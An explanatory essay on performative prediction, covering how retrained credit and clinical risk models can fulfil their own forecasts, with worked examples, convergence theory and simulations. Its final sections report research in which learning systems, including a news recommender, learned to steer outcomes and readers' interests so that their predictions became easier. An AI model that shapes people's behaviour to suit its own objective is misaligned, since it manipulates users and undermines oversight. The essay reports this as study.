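# When accurate adaptive risk models amplify the downturns they predict

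## How a forecast of risk can change the risk

A risk model uses statistics to estimate how likely or how large a bad outcome is, such as a loan default or a trading loss. Banks use risk models to decide whom to lend to and on what terms, trading firms use them to decide how much to hold, and public agencies use them to decide where to send help or inspectors. Because people act on the estimates, the estimates can change the outcomes. In a downturn, this effect may build on itself, as higher estimates lead to tighter decisions, which lead to worse results, which then go back into the model as new data.

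An invented example shows how a forecast can change the risk it estimates. A bank gives a furniture maker a credit line of €200,000, and the firm usually draws about €120,000 of it to buy timber before its own customers pay. Sales slow across the trade. In March the bank's model estimates a 6% chance that the firm will default within a year, up from 2% the year before. The loan officer follows bank policy for that score and cuts the line to €100,000. The firm has to repay €20,000 at once and has nothing left for the next timber bill. Its supplier stops delivering, two orders go out late, a customer cancels, and in September the firm defaults.

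One default isn't enough to judge a 6% estimate, so suppose the bank has a hundred customers like this one. Six would have defaulted if the bank had left their credit lines alone, as the model estimated, but the bank cuts the lines and ten default. The bank's analysts conclude that the model was too optimistic and refit it to the new data. The following spring, similar firms score about 10% and the officer cuts their credit lines by more, even though nobody at the bank has made an obvious mistake.

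### The four links

Retraining means refitting a deployed model to newly observed data and deploying it again. An adaptive model is one whose owner updates its estimates regularly from recent data. The claim that adaptive risk models can amplify a downturn is a chain of four links:

1. The model's estimate rises as conditions worsen.
2. Decisions tighten in response.
3. The tightening worsens the outcome.
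4. The worse outcome enters the data and raises the next estimate.

The chain is only as good as its weakest link, and each can fail for ordinary reasons.

A lender's estimate of default risk may barely change after one poor quarter if the lender averages default rates over a whole business cycle. But even a credit model that hasn't been retrained for years can give a struggling firm a higher risk score, because its inputs typically include sales and late payments.

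The bank may not tighten credit either. The contract may bar it from cancelling the line, a state guarantee may cover the loss, or the officer may judge that the firm is worth supporting. The officer may also cut the line but would have done so anyway after reading about the slump in the newspaper, in which case the model did not cause the tightening.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the tightening worsens the outcome. The furniture maker might have found another lender, or might have failed even with its credit line. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes two sequences that look alike to the people involved. In one, a belief leads to behaviour that makes the belief true. In the other, the belief reflects a fact that already existed. Telling them apart requires asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. The people involved tend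 to assume that their belief only followed the facts, which is not a foolish assumption, since many banks do fail because they are insolvent.

Researchers can sometimes test directly what would have happened without a forecast. In the school experiments that Biggs describes, they picked pupils at random, convinced the teacher that these pupils had unusual potential, and compared their results with those of their classmates at the end of the year. An equivalent experiment in credit would give a loan officer different scores for equally weak firms, and few lenders would agree to that. Economic historians who study bank runs have used a cruder method. They check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks can predict its failure, and treat self-fulfilling panic as a plausible explanation for the failures they can't predict this way. But those failures also include any caused by real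 weaknesses that the historians could not measure.

Finally, the worse outcome may not raise the next estimate. If analysts record which credit lines the bank cut, they can estimate separately how firms fare with and without credit, so they need not take ten failures as a sign that the firms were weaker all along. Giving heavy weight to older data slows the rise in the estimate but does not prevent it.

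### Why the effect can run either way

The same 6% estimate could have led the officer to help the furniture maker survive. Suppose the officer sees the score, phones the owner and spreads the repayments over two more years, and that with such help only three firms in a hundred default instead of six. The estimate has again changed the outcome, this time for the better. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it, so the term covers both cases. In the paper's credit example, a bank estimates that an applicant is risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. But the paper also mentions forecasts of where crime will occur, which may lead police to go there and deter it.

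Predictions in everyday software can also fulfill or defeat themselves. Hardt (2026) notes in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that people click on what a recommendation system ranks highly, so the ranking tends to come true. Drivers who follow a traffic forecast, however, jam the road it recommended. Often people predict an outcome to prevent it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the examples of predicting disease to cure it and poverty to alleviate it.

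Whether a forecast raises or lowers the risk depends partly on how people respond to one another. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers choosing a route are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A weak firm's creditors look more like the depositors, because a supplier who expects the bank to withdraw its credit has good reason to demand cash first.

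When a warning leads to help that keeps a firm from defaulting, it later looks like a false alarm. The next round of retraining will then lower the risk estimates for similar firms, perhaps until the help stops. If lenders instead respond by cutting the firm's credit and it defaults, the warning looks accurate, or even too mild. A bank that judges its model only by its track record will therefore tend to trust harmful warnings more than helpful ones.

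### Two kinds of accuracy

A risk model may be called accurate for its calibration or its discrimination, and it can have one without the other. A model is well calibrated if its predicted default rates match the observed rates, so that about six in a hundred of the firms it scores at 6% go on to default. It discriminates well if it ranks the firms that will default as riskier than those that will not. If 4% of all firms default and a model gives every firm a score of 4%, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for distinguishing sound firms from failing ones. If another model ranks every firm correctly but doubles every rate, a bank could use it to choose customers well but would set aside far too much for losses.

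The furniture makers' bank would notice a calibration problem, because the model predicted six defaults and there were ten. Retraining would address it. The bank would probably see no problem with discrimination, because the officer cut credit to the firms with high scores and those firms then defaulted more often, so the ranking looks better than before.

Economists call a rule or habit procyclical if it tends to enlarge swings in the economy or markets. The term covers much more than the four links. A bank manager who lends freely in every boom and turns everyone away in every slump is procyclical without using a model. Evidence that lending is procyclical therefore does not by itself show that a model's results are feeding back into it.

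### Bank capital in plain terms

Loan officers often do not decide alone whether to tighten lending, because regulators tie the capital a bank must hold to the riskiness of its loans. Capital here means shareholders' funds, which absorb losses before depositors lose anything. The capital requirement is the minimum capital a bank must hold against its loans and other assets, and the capital buffer is anything it holds above that minimum.

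Before applying the requirement, the bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight, which is generally higher for riskier loans. Suppose the requirement is 8% of weighted loans. A €1 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €500,000 and needs €40,000 of capital. If the risk weight rises to 75%, the same loan needs €60,000, even though the borrower has not missed a payment. A bank with capital well above its minimum can absorb the increase, but one close to the minimum has to raise new money from shareholders, which is hard in a slump, or lend less.

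Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets the risk weight, which barely changes with the bank's own estimates. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, approved banks calculate risk weights using their own risk models and a formula that regulators prescribe. One input is the probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that a borrower defaults within a year; the furniture maker's 2% and 6% were PDs. Another is the loss given default (LGD), the share of a loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults. If the bank recovers €600,000 of a €1 million loan by selling the borrower's premises, the LGD is 40%. When a firm's PD triples, an IRB bank needs more capital for the loan, while a bank on the standardised approach needs about as much as before. Researchers who study the crises of 2008 and 2020 can therefore compare loans under the two approaches.

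### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

In a 1928 monograph, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are in general impossible, because people's reactions can defeat them. He gave the example of Sherlock Holmes fleeing by train to Dover. Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off on the way, but Moriarty can work that out too, and so on without end. Morgenstern (1937), in *The Limits of Economics*, stood by these conclusions and also described the opposite effect. If the public mistakes an ordinary depression for the end of capitalism, the belief will at least aggravate or prolong the depression. The American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) named such cases in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. In his parable, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 but fails because its depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and queue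 for their money. A self-fulfilling prophecy in his sense begins as a false belief and prompts behaviour that makes it true, after which the prophet cites events as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, he calls the opposite a "suicidal prophecy". His definition does not quite fit the furniture makers, because their 6% was correct for the lending terms they had at the time. Biggs's definition comes closer because it includes beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where arbitrary means that a different belief would have created a different reality.

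In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and Herbert Simon in a separate work, answered Morgenstern's pessimism. Grunberg and Modigliani, as Palacio-Vera explains, imagined a commodity whose suppliers base their price expectations partly on a published forecast, so that the forecast moves the price. They assumed that the price has upper and lower limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. The actual price cannot fall below the lowest possible forecast or rise above the highest, so at some forecast within that range the two must be equal. Simon made the same kind of argument for election polls that sway voters. Both proofs show that a correct public forecast exists, but, as Perdomo points out, neither gives an efficient way to find it. A forecaster would have to know how people react, including how far they believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera doubts that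 forecasters would ever learn so much. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, narrowed the result by showing that a statistically correct forecast may fail to exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most self-defeating cases at least one correct forecast exists in principle.

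The condition about sudden jumps matters for lenders because they often use cut-offs. Suppose the bank offers help to every furniture maker that scores above 5%, and help lowers the default rate from 6% to 3%. Then no score is right, because a score of 6% brings help and the default rate falls to 3%, while a score of 3% brings no help and the rate is 6%. Under a different policy, more than one score can be right. If the bank offers no help and cuts credit lines only for scores above 8%, a score of 6% leaves the lines open and 6% of firms default, while a score of 10% leads the bank to cut the lines and 10% default.

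## What repeated retraining converges to

When the furniture makers' bank refit its model, the estimate for similar firms rose from 6% to about 10%. If the bank refits every spring, its estimates may settle, alternate between two values or keep climbing. The outcome depends mainly on how strongly the default rate responds to the prediction and whether it responds gradually or in jumps.

### A model and the data it produces

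Ordinary machine learning assumes the source of the data stays the same whatever the analyst does. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write θ for a model's parameters, the numbers that fitting adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases and outcomes that results once people act on that model's predictions. At the furniture makers' bank, the model that scored firms at 6% led to data with ten defaults in a hundred. A bank does not normally know the map D from models to data, and learns one point on it with each model it deploys.

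To judge a model, the analyst chooses a loss function ℓ, a measure of prediction error such as the squared difference between the predicted and the actual outcome. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, and E stands for the average. The parameters appear twice in the formula, because a change to the model changes the predictions and also the data that test them. That makes performative risk hard to minimise directly. Most organisations simply retrain again and again, which the paper calls repeated risk minimisation:

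θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z ~ D(θₜ)

A stable point is a model that retraining returns unchanged, because it is already the best fit to the data its own use produces. It is not necessarily the performative optimum, which is the model with the lowest performative risk.

The framework also assumes that the map stays fixed, so deploying the same model in two different years yields the same data. Its basic form therefore leaves out recessions, which can change the data even when the model stays the same.

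### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if three conditions hold:

- The loss is smooth. A small change in the data or the model changes the slope of the loss only a little, by at most k times as much.
- The loss is strongly convex. Plotted against the parameters, it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c, so it has one clear lowest point.
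- The data are not too sensitive to the model. If two models differ by one unit, the data they produce differ by at most ε units, and ε is smaller than c/k.

The paper measures the difference between two data distributions with the earth mover's distance, the least effort needed to turn one into the other if both were piles of soil.

The proof follows two models through one round of retraining. Their data differ by at most ε times the distance between the models. This changes the slope of the loss by at most k times the difference in the data. Because the loss curves by at least c, its lowest point moves by at most the change in slope divided by c. After one round, the models are therefore at most ρ = εk/c times as far apart as before. If ρ is 0.5, the distance at least halves each round. When ρ is below 1, two different stable points cannot exist, because retraining would have to bring them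 closer together while leaving both where they are. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) later showed in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that no faster rate can be guaranteed, by constructing a problem in which the distance shrinks by no more than the factor ρ per round.

The guarantee no longer holds if any of the conditions fails, according to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), though retraining may still settle. Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. For strong convexity, they use a model with a single parameter from −1 to 1, an outcome equal to a tiny fraction of that parameter, and a loss that is a sloping straight line, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range. If the outcome is even slightly positive, the best parameter is −1. That makes the next outcome slightly negative, so the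 best parameter becomes 1, and the model jumps between the two extremes forever, however weak its influence on the outcome.

No lender would choose that loss, but the condition still excludes many models, including neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead requires the loss to be strongly convex in the predictions, as squared error is. Under that weaker requirement, retraining converges to a single set of predictions, or close to one, although many settings of the parameters might yield them. The result also requires a stricter limit on how the data may shift when the model changes. For instance, no kind of borrower may disappear from the data altogether.

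### The same process with a single number

Hardt reduces the problem to a form that fits on one line. The outcome has a part that does not depend on the model, the underlying rate s, and a part that follows the prediction:

outcome = s + b × prediction

The feedback strength b is the number of points by which the default rate moves when the predicted rate moves by one point. In terms of the four links, it combines the second and third: how much the bank tightens, and how much damage the tightening does. If the bank then refits its model by least squares, the best prediction is the average outcome it has just observed, so the next prediction equals the last outcome. At a stable point the prediction p equals the outcome it produces:

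p = s + b × p, so p = s / (1 − b)

Subtracting this equation from the one for an ordinary round shows that each retraining multiplies the difference between the prediction and the stable point by b. If b is between −1 and 1, the difference shrinks and the predictions converge. They approach from one side if b is positive and alternate above and below the stable point if b is negative. This agrees with the general theorem, because with squared error ρ is the absolute value of b.

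At b = 1 there is no stable point. Each retraining adds the underlying rate s to the previous estimate, so if s is 2%, a bank that starts with an estimate of 2% goes to 4%, 6% and 8%. Above 1, the formula for the stable point gives an impossible negative default rate, and the estimates climb ever faster. At b = −1 a stable point exists, but if the bank starts anywhere else, its estimates alternate above and below that point without getting closer.

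Hardt focuses mainly on strong feedback, which a penalty on large predictions can damp. The paper also shows how to estimate b from successive models and applies the same equation to language models trained on text that earlier models generated.

### A shock that ends

Suppose that s, the underlying default rate, is 2% and b is 0.4. With repeated retraining, predicted and actual defaults settle at 2/0.6, or 3.33%. Then a slump raises s to 3%.

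If the model is frozen and keeps predicting 3.33%, defaults are 3 + 0.4 × 3.33 = 4.33%, and the prediction stays one point too low for as long as the slump lasts. If the bank retrains, defaults are also 4.33% in the first period, but the bank then predicts 4.33% and tightens further. Defaults rise to 4.73%, then 4.89%, and would approach 5.00% if the slump continued. At 5.00%, the model's prediction would be exactly right, but defaults would be two-thirds of a point higher than under the frozen model.

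In the table the slump lasts three periods and the underlying rate then returns to 2%. All figures are percentages.

| Period | Underlying rate | Defaults, frozen model | Prediction, retrained model | Defaults, retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.33 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.73 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.33 | 4.73 | 4.89 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.33 | 4.89 | 3.96 |
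| 5 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.96 | 3.58 |
| 6 | 2 | 3.33 | 3.58 | 3.43 |

With the frozen model, defaults exceed their old level by one point in each of three periods, for a total of 3.0 points, while with retraining the excess eventually adds up to 5.0. Slightly more than half of the extra two points comes after the slump is over, when the bank is still basing its lending on estimates from the bad years. In period 4, the retrained model's estimate is almost a point too high, while the frozen model's is right again.

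Retraining multiplies the total excess defaults from any temporary shock by 1/(1 − b), however long the shock lasts. The multiplier is 1.25 if b is 0.2, 1.67 if it is 0.4, and 5 if it is 0.8. A modest error in estimating b therefore changes the multiplier far more when feedback is strong than when it is weak.

Real economies have repeated slumps, so the retrained model may never reach a stable point. Hardt shows that if s and b follow a repeating cycle and b stays safely within the limits, the predictions settle into a cycle too. Suppose the underlying rate swings smoothly between 2% and 3% in an eight-year cycle. If the prediction never changes, defaults also swing by one point. If the bank retrains once a year and b = 0.4, defaults swing by about 1.3 points and peak roughly half a year later. The amplification is smaller than in a permanent slump because conditions turn before the estimates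 have caught up.

The example assumes that b is positive, meaning that the bank tightens and that tightening causes defaults. It shows the effect of the fourth link given the other three, but it doesn't show that real slumps work this way.

By the same arithmetic, retraining reduces excess defaults if b is negative. Suppose that banks respond to high scores by rescheduling debts, and that b is −0.4. Before the slump, defaults settle at 2/1.4, or 1.43%. When the underlying rate rises to 3%, defaults settle at 2.43% under the frozen model. With retraining, the estimates rise, more firms get help, and defaults settle at 2.14% after a few small swings around that level. If the slump ends after three periods, excess defaults total 2.1 points with retraining and 3.0 without.

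In both versions, the retrained model's estimate differs from the underlying rate. During a lasting slump, for borrowers with an underlying rate of 3%, the model estimates 5% if the feedback is harmful and 2.14% if it is helpful. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists both errors among the known hazards of retraining. Its example of underestimation is a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, whose later estimates fall because care succeeds.

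### What the example leaves out

The frozen model's estimate in the example doesn't change with the slump, whereas most credit models' estimates do, because their inputs change. If weaker sales figures raised the frozen model's estimate by one point, defaults would reach 4.73% in the first period without retraining. Part of the amplification attributed to retraining in the example can therefore occur without it.

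The example also follows a fixed group of borrowers and omits the losses that banks avoid by refusing bad loans. If a bank lends to a hundred applicants, ninety with a 2% chance of default and ten with a 20% chance, it would expect 3.8% of them to default. If it rejects the riskier ten, it would expect 2% of its borrowers to default. A bank's own default rate may therefore fall as it tightens lending, even if some of the firms it rejects fail as a result and cause their suppliers to fail too. The b measured from the bank's own accounts might be negative while the b for the whole economy is positive.

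Using a single b for all borrowers is another simplification. It means that retraining scales all the default rates up or down together without changing the ranking of borrowers. Hardt's equations also allow each type of borrower to have its own s and b, which can change the ranking. Suppose that small firms have an underlying default rate of 2% but depend heavily on bank credit, with a b of 0.6, and that large firms have an underlying rate of 3% and a b of 0.1. Small firms settle at 5% and large firms at 3.33%. The model ranks small firms as riskier, and the observed default rates match that ranking, although small firms would be safer than large ones if the model had no influence.

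Finally, the theory assumes that the response is a straight line, which cannot hold everywhere because default rates stop at 0 and 100%. Hardt shows that some curved responses lead to the same recursion. If the logarithm of the odds of default is a linear function of the model's score, and the analyst fits the model with the standard loss for logistic regression, the scores follow the equation above. So a smooth bend in the response is not much of a problem for the theory, although a jump in the response is still a problem.

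### Cut-offs and strong influence

With a cut-off, a tiny change in the model can move a firm from one treatment to another. This breaks the third condition, because the data no longer change gradually with the model. In the earlier example, the bank helps firms that score above 5%, which lowers their default rate from 6% to 3%. If the bank retrains each year on the latest results, its scores alternate between 6% and 3% indefinitely, and its prediction is wrong every year.

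A cut-off can also make the effect of a temporary shock permanent, which cannot happen in the straight-line example while b is below 1. If the bank cuts credit lines only for scores above 8%, scores of 6% and 10% are both correct, as shown earlier. Suppose the bank starts at 6% and 9% of firms default in one bad year. The bank retrains, scores similar firms at 9% and cuts their lines. Conditions then return to normal, but 10% of firms default because their lines are cut, so the bank's next score is 10%, the worse of the two stable points, and the lines stay cut. The bank cannot tell from its recent data that only 6% would default if it restored the lines, because those data include no such firms with open lines.

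Farina and Perdomo (2026) say in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common in practice. They cite Wisconsin public schools, which assign help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. Actual graduation rates jump at that cut-off. Their remedy is to pick at random among several models. An organisation that does this can always reach a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data. The bank that offers help, for example, could use a score just above 5% for a third of firms and one just below 5% for the rest. The first group gets help and defaults at 3%, the others default at 6%, and the average is 5%, which matches the scores. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond. It covers any learning method whose average loss over time comes to match that of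 the best fixed model in hindsight, including gradient descent, the usual way of training models in small steps.

The first version of this remedy could take many deployments, and even a large platform may be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, sharply reduce the number. In their version, making the mixture ten times as accurate takes a fixed number of extra deployments, roughly proportional to the number of parameters. They also show that if the loss is well behaved and ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is a stable model, so the organisation can stop randomising. This last result does not help a bank with a hard cut-off, which would have to treat equally weak firms differently at random.

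Strong influence can make the stable point hard to compute even without jumps. For a single number, the formula s/(1 − b) gives the stable point directly, without retraining. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that for models with many parameters that have to stay within bounds, computing it becomes intractable almost as soon as ρ exceeds 1. The task is then as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) in a general game, and computer scientists doubt that a fast method exists. The result holds even with squared error and a straight-line response, but it concerns the worst case, so a particular credit model with strong feedback may still be easy to solve.

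### Simulated credit scoring

Researchers have tried repeated retraining on credit data, but only in simulations. Perdomo and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to ten features from the records of 18,357 people in a public data set, 45% of whom had defaulted. They let the simulated applicants change three of these features to look safer: how much of their credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many property loans they held. The sensitivity ε set how far applicants could change them. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was low, but it did not converge when ε was high, and in a version with only two features the model swung back and forth.

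The theorem's condition turned out to be stricter than necessary. Only one setting, ε = 0.01, met the condition for full retraining. No setting met the corresponding condition for a variant that takes one small gradient step per round, but the variant still converged when ε was small. A bank whose model fails the condition therefore can't conclude that retraining won't converge.

Khorsandi and colleagues ran a different simulation on data from the same source, using a neural network and a procedure designed by Mofakhami and colleagues. Applicants with a higher predicted risk were more likely to be rejected, and rejected applicants replaced their easily changed features with values drawn at random from the population. They compared retraining on only the latest data with retraining on a mixture of the latest and older data, averaging the results over 500 runs. Using the last two data sets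 instead of one nearly halved the amount by which each deployment shifted the model's loss. Longer windows reduced these shifts further, with diminishing returns, but sometimes made predictions worse during retraining. After 50 rounds, all the versions had reached practically the same point.

These simulations are weak evidence about downturns, since neither includes borrowers who default because the bank tightened credit. In the first, applicants change their data but not their repayment. In the second, the link between an applicant's features and the chance of default never changes. Unlike a credit spiral, the swings arise because applicants adjust to avoid whatever the model currently penalises, which resembles a negative b. With a positive b, the estimates move steadily in one direction.

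For the same reason, using older data helps less against a spiral than against swings. If the bank in the default example bases each prediction on the average of the last two periods, defaults peak at 4.77% instead of 4.89%. Excess defaults still add up to 5.0 points, because the estimates also take longer to come down.

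## Why an accurate model can still do harm

If a bank retrains until its estimates stop changing, its model fits the results of its own lending, but the lending may still have done damage. In the earlier example of a lasting slump, retraining made the estimates accurate but raised defaults.

Anyone judging a model in use therefore has to ask three separate questions: whether the predicted rates match the observed ones (calibration), whether the model ranks people correctly (discrimination), and whether outcomes are better than they would have been without it. A bank can check the first two in its own records, but those records don't show how the same borrowers would have fared under different decisions.

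### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Proofs from the 1950s showed only that correct forecasts exist. Perdomo gives an efficient way to find them, without the proofs' condition about sudden jumps. He assumes only that the outcome has upper and lower limits, that a prediction affects a person's outcome but not the features used to predict it, and that people keep reacting in the same way.

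One version of the method works case by case. For each possible prediction, the algorithm adds up its past errors, giving most weight to similar cases that received similar predictions. It then picks the prediction at which these errors cancel out, or predicts 0 or 100% if they don't cancel anywhere on the scale. After many rounds, the forecaster keeps all the prediction rules the process has produced and applies one at random to each new case. The calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a hundred times as much data makes it about ten times smaller. The guarantee can cover many overlapping groups of people at once, as well as the overall average.

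Perdomo shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a predictor calibrated in this way is also stable. But he also constructs a case where such a predictor is useless.

In this case, the forecaster cannot tell people apart. The outcome occurs one percentage point more often than announced if the forecaster announces a rate of 50% or less, and one point less often if the forecaster announces more than 50%, so no single forecast is right. Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin each time to choose between announcing 50% and 50.1%. The outcome then occurs 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1% after the higher one. The forecast and the outcome rate both average 50.05%, so a test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike would miss the one-point error in each.

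The average squared error is about 0.25, the same as from predicting 50% for every toss of a fair coin. The forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster always announced 0%, the outcome would occur 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01.

Announcing 100% would also give an error of 0.01, because the outcome would then occur 99% of the time. So if the outcome is default, the error can be at its lowest whether almost everyone repays or almost nobody does. The example is extreme because, apart from the jump, its feedback strength is 1, and few lenders influence their borrowers that much. It proves that a calibrated forecast can be useless, but not that this happens often.

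### Better ranking through worse treatment

Harm to patients can make a model's ranking of them look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) uses as its main example a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has severe side effects, and experts advise the hospital to use it less. The hospital reserves it for the patients who are likely to live longest, and its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to it. The hospital now treats only the patients who don't benefit.

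Suppose, as an invented example, that a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it. The AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Before the hospital starts using the model, the AUC is 0.60. Afterwards, patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy and 20 more of them die. The AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates are now further apart.

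Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people use it with a given cut-off. They call it harmful if some group has worse outcomes than under the earlier policy. A model can be both, and its accuracy on historical data does not affect whether it is harmful. A rising AUC does not always mean harm either. The table shows what a change in the AUC implies, leaving out cases where outcomes stay the same.

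| Who gets the treatment under the new policy | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| People at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| People likely to have a good outcome | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| People likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

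The radiotherapy example is in the bottom row. The furniture makers belong there too if credit counts as the treatment, because the bank used to leave every credit line open and now does so only for firms it expects to repay. Offering extra help to risky firms when no firm got it before is in the top row. If the help works, the risky firms default less, the gap between their default rate and that of other firms narrows, and the AUC falls.

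*Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) simulates a similar case with home loans. Low-income applicants have a 30% chance of becoming homeowners without a loan and about 81% with one. A model trained on past decisions predicts that they will not become homeowners. If lenders respond by approving more low-income applicants from a disadvantaged group, more of them buy homes. The model's accuracy for that group falls further as lenders approve more of these applicants.

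Calibration gives a clearer signal than discrimination, at least at first. The radiotherapy model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated for each group both before and after a hospital starts using it, meaning its predictions match the group's survival rate, then those rates have not changed. For each group, either the treatment stayed the same or changing it made no difference to survival.

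Retraining can remove this warning. If the hospital refits its model to the new data, the model predicts 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. These patients still get no radiotherapy, and 20% survive. The refitted model is calibrated before and after its own deployment because deploying it changes nothing: the data used to refit it already included the harm.

The proofs assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no feature, that the earlier policy treated everyone or nobody, and that the mix of patients stays the same. With more features, several kinds of patient could share one score, and gains for some could offset losses for others without changing calibration. A credit model may also lose its calibration because the economy got worse, so a bank can't use the table to tell whether its model did harm in a recession. Still, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models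 whose AUC rose by more than 0.1, even when they simulated treatment effects in a reasonable range.

### What the lowest error rewards

A bank might try to avoid a bad stable point by looking for the performative optimum, the model with the lowest average error on the data that its own use produces. Perdomo and colleagues explain the difference with a biased coin. The coin has a visible feature X, which is +1 or −1, and the model predicts a chance of heads of ½ + θX. The actual chance also depends on the prediction:

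chance of heads = ½ + μX + εθX

μ is the coin's bias without feedback, and ε has the same role as the feedback strength b. With squared error, an analyst who ignores the feedback would set θ to μ. The stable point is μ/(1 − ε), and the performative optimum is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table shows the results for μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.1.

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads when X = +1 | Actual chance | Average squared error |
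|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0.200 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 0.2020 |
| Stable point | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| Performative optimum | 0.250 | 75.0% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

The optimal model is not calibrated: it predicts 75% when the actual chance is 72.5%. Its error is lowest because the average squared error has two parts. If the prediction is p and the actual chance is q, the error is

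q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² measures how far the prediction is from the actual chance, and it is zero at the stable point. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the outcome is, and it falls as q moves away from 50%. Slightly exaggerating the prediction makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the error by more than the mismatch adds.

The gain is tiny in the coin example but can be large when feedback is stronger. In the earlier formula for defaults, with b = 0.4, the prediction with the lowest squared error for firms with an underlying default rate of 2% is 0%. The bank then leaves their credit unchanged and 2% default, compared with 3.33% at the stable point. For very weak firms with an underlying rate of 40%, the best prediction is 100%, which raises their default rate to 80%, compared with 67% at the stable point. Minimising the error would therefore reduce defaults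 among sound firms and increase them among very weak ones, in both cases because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

### Whether a learner would steer outcomes

Ordinary retraining doesn't search for this optimum. Each round fits the model to data the bank has already collected, which the new model can't change, so fitting doesn't reward influence on later outcomes. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that repeated refitting, repeated small gradient steps and prediction markets all lead to forecasts that come true or nearly so. An incentive to steer outcomes arises when someone rewards or selects models for how well they predict after deployment.

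Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested when learning algorithms respond to such an incentive. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the algorithm behaves as if it did not. In their simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the correct prediction for each is 0. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes easier to predict in the next round.

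Models trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to predict above 0.5 later received data that was easier to predict, so they scored better and were duplicated more often. With large populations, the models often failed the test, even though they were still scored on prediction error.

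The same behavior sometimes appeared without selection among copies. In another test, a program played a game against its own previous move and was rewarded only for the current round, so it should have ignored the effect of its move on later rounds. In three of five runs, a program trained with a standard method called Q-learning still chose the move that helps in the next round about 80–90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it learned to associate the helpful move with the good results that followed.

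Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where the top article increases readers' interest in its subject and readers who dislike the selection visit less. Population-based training made the recommendation model more accurate, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further and changed the mix of readers faster. Compared with other models of the same accuracy, models trained this way caused larger changes only when accuracy was above 60%, which suggests that only fairly good models could exploit the effect. The researchers built the influence on readers into the simulation, so the experiment shows that population-based training can increase such influence, but not how much influence real news sites have.

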